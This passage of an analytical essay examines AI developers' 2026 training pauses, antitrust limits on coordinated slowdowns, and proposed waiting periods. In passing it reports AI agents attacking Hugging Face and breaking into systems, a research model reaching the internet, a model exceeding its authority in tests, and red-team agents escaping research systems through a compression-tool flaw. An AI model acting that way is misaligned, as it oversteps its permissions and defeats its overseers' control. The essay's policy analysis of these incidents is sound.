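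On 14 September CNN reported that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the talks had begun before that month's calls for a slower pace, according to Rubio-Licht. The companies therefore went from praise to negotiations within 62 days. As of early December, less than a month before Hassabis's deadline, they do not seem to have announced a founding agreement or an opening date. Meanwhile, the signatories of the White House accord had agreed to coordinate work on its standards through the Frontier Model Forum, which may take over some of the proposed body's tasks.

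### What competition law forbids

If the body coordinated a slowdown, it might break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. European Union law forbids agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions those that limit "technical development".

Competitors may usually share a safety finding. If Alder tells Birch about a jailbreak, Birch can fix its model, and the two companies still compete on price, quality and speed. But if they agree to delay their next models by 60 days, customers have to wait for better products and can't avoid the delay by switching between them. American courts treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal almost automatically. For most other cooperation, they weigh the benefits against the harm.

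An agreement may break competition law even if its motive is good. An American society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, ruling that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. A court might be more sympathetic to a short, narrow pause after a serious accident, but Alder's lawyers couldn't promise that.

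The authorities have reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because companies have used them to hold back safety improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would have the opposite purpose, but it would also be an agreement between rivals to develop their products more slowly.

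Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett addressed this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses related work and notifies the others, who pause too. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme and named competition law as an obstacle. The last column of the table applies the rules above to each version.

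| Version | Why the other developers pause | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low if each company decides alone |
| Agreement | They have promised each other | High |
| Shared auditor | They have agreed to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | High, because there is still an agreement |
| Legal requirement | The law orders them to | Low |

Birch can therefore legally postpone its run because it saw Alder postpone, as long as the two haven't agreed to do so. Conditional promises are riskier. A public offer from Birch to wait as long as Alder waits would be good evidence of reciprocity, but a regulator could see it as an invitation to collude. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its rival to end a price war.

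### Ways to get permission

Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. During the coronavirus pandemic, the department promised to answer requests about public health within seven days. A favourable reply doesn't bind American states, the European Commission or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. A competitor left out of the agreement might well sue, since xAI brought a competition case against OpenAI and Apple in August 2025.

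Encouragement from the White House gives companies much less protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. The developers' agreement with President Trump to set standards together therefore wouldn't protect a private deal to delay models.

The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives them a defence against federal and state competition claims if they keep to the agreement. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also pass an exemption for AI safety, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. That exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, and Congress set it to expire after about ten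 years.

A neutral standard-setter would help if it published technical tests and let each company decide how to respond to the results. It would have to be neutral in practice. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. The company had helped pack a standards meeting with people recruited to vote down a rival plastic product. Smaller AI developers could bring a similar complaint, and one has already called the larger developers a cartel.

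FINRA also has legal support that Hassabis's body would initially lack. American law requires most stockbrokers to join it, and a government agency reviews its rules. In cases about stock exchanges, the Supreme Court has granted immunity from competition law where an agency supervised the conduct, and refused it where no agency could review the exchange's actions. A voluntary AI body that ordered a slowdown without such supervision would probably not be immune.

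### Obstacle or excuse

Competition law does pose some real obstacles to cooperation. Amodei has said that a collective slowdown would need an antitrust waiver. American guidance became less clear in December 2024, when the two federal competition agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them at the time. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, so a cautious lawyer may reject a harmless proposal.

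But competition law doesn't explain most of what the companies have failed to do. They could test each other's models again, Anthropic and Google could publish perplexity scores as OpenAI did, and any of them could pause alone. They could also lobby together for a law requiring them all to pause, because American competition law generally protects joint appeals to government.

The size of the legal risk matters too. Suppose a joint 60-day delay would cost Alder $1 billion in lost sales, and customers could prove losses of $200 million. Tripled damages would be $600 million, so if Alder thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing the case, its expected cost is $60 million. If Alder were willing to give up $1 billion for safety, it probably wouldn't refuse because of another $60 million, though its executives might still worry about prosecution.

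Competition law is therefore probably a serious barrier to a binding agreement on the pace of development, but a poor excuse for not cooperating in other ways. A developer that considers it the main barrier to a joint pause could draft the agreement, submit it to the Justice Department and publish the reply. A refusal would be strong evidence for the developer's view. If the department approved the agreement, rivals that still declined to sign would need a reason other than competition law.

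## Pauses and delays in 2026 and how rivals responded

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work in 2026. Neither did so by agreement with a rival, so competition law did not prevent it. Most of these slowdowns followed an accident or failed test at the company itself. The clearest exception is Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January. It is therefore the best test so far of whether rivals will slow down in return, and by early December none seemed to have done so.

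| Developer and date | Work stopped | Stated reason | Length | Could outsiders check? | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra was dangerous in cyberattacks | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | No | Anthropic paused some training too |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, outside cyber evaluations | Break-ins by its own agents | Several weeks | METR reviewed the incidents | OpenAI's pause probably overlapped |
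| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | No | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5; Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model overstepped its authority in tests | No end date given | Only that it was not on sale | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; Google released more Gemini 4 models |
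| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks | Not the public; METR perhaps | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

### Two pauses in one summer

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could restart. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

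Anthropic announced on 31 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, that it had paused its own higher-risk training. Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks, so it may have begun before OpenAI's announcement rather than in response to it. OpenAI's pause was already known by then, because Sam Altman had said that the attack forced the company to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

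The two companies also had similar accidents. Fortune (2026) noted that they gave similar accounts of how their agents had defied instructions, and that some people in the industry credited both pauses to a July open letter from employees of AI companies. Either the accidents or the letter would explain the timing, even if neither company was responding to the other.

### OpenAI's September pause

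OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered more work than the first but was shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

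During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several routes out, including one through a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and OpenAI reported the flaw to Brotli's developers. The flaw is now on public record, which gives outsiders some evidence that the testing took place, but not that training stopped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

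The public learned of the pause by 25 September, but OpenAI didn't disclose until 23 October that it had ended. A rival that had stopped training in response could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed work. No rival seems to have stopped. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, probably without knowing of the pause, and Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October.

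OpenAI's rivals learned of its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra through the press. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test, the others pause related work too. Google instead released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November. OpenAI also seems to have kept releasing models, since by then Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* was comparing the last of Google's three with a model called GPT-6.2 Sol.

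### Why a forced pause is a weak signal

A developer whose agents have just broken into another company has to stop them, whatever it thinks of its rivals or of safety. Suppose 95 per cent of trustworthy firms and 85 per cent of untrustworthy ones would pause in that position. A rival that was 50 per cent sure the firm was trustworthy before the pause should be only 53 per cent sure afterwards. In the earlier example, Alder's voluntary pause raised Birch's belief to 73 per cent, because far fewer untrustworthy firms would have made that choice.

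A delay ordered by a government gives rivals even less information. Fortune (2026) reported that American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, shortly after forcing the suspension of two Anthropic models. Rivals can't infer from either company's compliance what it would do voluntarily.

Observers can learn something about a developer's motives even from a forced pause, if the developer goes further than the accident requires. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for its stronger models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs. On a fixed computing budget, that work would shrink by a sixth, equivalent to stopping it for two months a year. This is a larger sacrifice than a two-week pause, and it continues after press coverage ends.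 But monitoring also protects OpenAI from another lawsuit, so a purely selfish company might do the same.

Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the summer pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively", Fortune reported.

### Anthropic's November delay

Three months later, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one.

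The company is using the time mainly to protect its models from theft and make them behave more reliably. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The staff transfers may be the more durable concession, because a company can restart a training run in a day but needs longer to rebuild the team for it.

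Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, six weeks of lost progress would have taken about 12 weeks to make a year earlier. But Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

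Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. If the computing clusters weren't going to be ready until January, Anthropic has given up nothing. METR's team inside the company could probably find out, and Anthropic has no veto over what METR reports about company practices. METR had apparently published nothing on the delay by early December.

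Anthropic's prospectus is another reason to believe that its schedule changed. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus, filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It also warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. In Quek's terms, this ties Anthropic's hands a little, although a lawsuit would be difficult if nobody outside the company could reconstruct the schedule.

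According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft. That makes it a weaker signal than Amodei's essay suggests, because the weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property and even a company with no interest in public safety would want to guard them. Delaying for Amodei's second reason, better alignment, is closer to a sacrifice for others' benefit.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding them to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what the delay will cost.

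Anthropic also had an earlier, longer delay. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its several-month lead.

### OpenAI's response

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own a few hours after Amodei's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share:

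- There should be limits on how much more intelligent AI becomes than people, even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.
- A developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

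Altman and Brockman did not announce a delay. They pointed instead to OpenAI's September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost", and to the publication of its perplexity scores. Both steps are concessions, but OpenAI took them before Amodei announced his delay, so they can't be a response to it.

Their proposal is also vague. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check that developers observed it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman himself called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI therefore did not match Anthropic's delay even with a pledge, since it promised no specific action by a specific date. Its proposal is closer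 to Amodei's ideas for legislation, which also include thresholds that a developer may not pass without better safeguards.

Anthropic could do something about one of OpenAI's complaints. Altman and Brockman wrote that they increasingly had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. A firm in an assurance game would make the same complaint. If they meant it, an announcement they couldn't verify was unlikely to change their minds. A statement from METR that the November run had been ready to start might have been more likely to do so.

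Google said even less about slowing down. Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google released it on 18 November, 23 days after Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay, and said it ranked first on one index of coding ability. Google had presumably trained the model well before the prospectus appeared, so the release shows that it kept selling new models but is not evidence that it decided to exploit Anthropic's restraint. None of Google, Meta or xAI seems to have announced a comparable delay by 3 December.

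It is too early to conclude that rivals have failed to match the delay. By 3 December, rivals who read the prospectus had known about it for 38 days, while any who waited for the essay had known for three. Anthropic's closest competitors had every reason to read the prospectus, so it is fairer to count from the earlier date for them.

### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making later ones more capable, though safety research is exempt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait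 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

A fixed wait slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. If a developer can't start on its next model until it is allowed to use the last one, each generation takes the building time plus the wait. The table shows how many generations it could complete in a year.

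| Days to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If AI cut the time needed to build each generation from 120 days to ten, a developer with no waiting period would go from three generations a year to more than 36. A 14-day wait would still allow 15, while a 90-day wait would keep the number below four. Anthropic's rule therefore slows the company little now and would not restrain it much if building sped up, whereas the legal version could.

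The effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because developers could keep using older models for research during the wait, and each new generation might be a bigger improvement than the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety group, thinks even the proposed legal periods are too short. Common Dreams (2026) quoted him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

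The safety exemption could also weaken the rule. Research on making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and for now Anthropic decides whether a project counts as safety research.

### Can one company slow down alone?

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026, was signed by 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. But it says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but doesn't ask the signatories' own employers to slow down first.

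Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

Anthropic's position in June was close to the letter's. It said the world should have the option to slow or pause, but that a pause would need all the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In September Amodei's plan still described limits on the pace of progress as something for companies in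 democratic countries to work out together (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*), whereas the November delay did not depend on anyone else.

Amodei justifies going first partly by the hope that other companies will copy good practices. He also says Anthropic's steps show that it believes in the legislation he wants. The second reason is stronger, because lawmakers could learn from a trial of the 14-day wait even if no rival adopts it.

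The year's events fit a moderate version of the employees' argument. Competition did not stop Anthropic from delaying a training run, but it may well have limited the delay to what the company could tolerate. If leads are as narrow as Amodei said, six weeks is a real sacrifice, and few companies would offer six months.

Anthropic also gave its rivals little reason to respond. It will start training when it is satisfied with its own safety work, whatever they do, so rivals can't extend the delay by matching it and lose nothing by ignoring it. If Anthropic had offered to wait another month for each competitor that let METR confirm a similar delay, we would have learned more from a refusal, although the offer might have worried Anthropic's competition lawyers.

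Amodei doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough. He argues that only a law can make every developer comply. His proposed law would require risk assessments before training, internal use and release, and would let regulators block a model at any of those stages. States could pass stricter rules. The law would remove most of the disadvantage an American company faces against domestic rivals when it goes first, but not its disadvantage against Chinese companies.

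### Too little, or too much

Many critics think the delays are far too small. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time may only legitimize further development. Zvi thinks even the standard Anthropic wants others to race towards is "woefully inadequate".

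Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. That would test the company's sincerity better than another delay would, because anyone could check the result.

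Other critics fear that restraint by some developers helps rivals who don't hold back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) mocks the idea that China would adopt an American speed limit, and quotes a complaint that Google isn't slowing down either. It also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a video start-up co-founder who thinks established companies would write the rules for frontier developers and keep others out.

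A six-week delay is too short for China to take the lead if Amodei is right that the United States is six to 12 months ahead. Repeated delays carry more risk, since four or five of that length would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept going. Amodei proposes slowing China's progress with export controls on chips while American companies slow down. Zvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

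Google is the harder case for Anthropic, because the gap between them may be only a few months and no export control applies. A law would bind both companies, but without one, each further delay reduces whatever lead Anthropic has.

Amodei calls a full pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That reason would not apply if those states paused too. Zvi has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. In January Amodei said he would prefer a joint pause if one could be enforced, but it is unclear from his November essay whether he still would.
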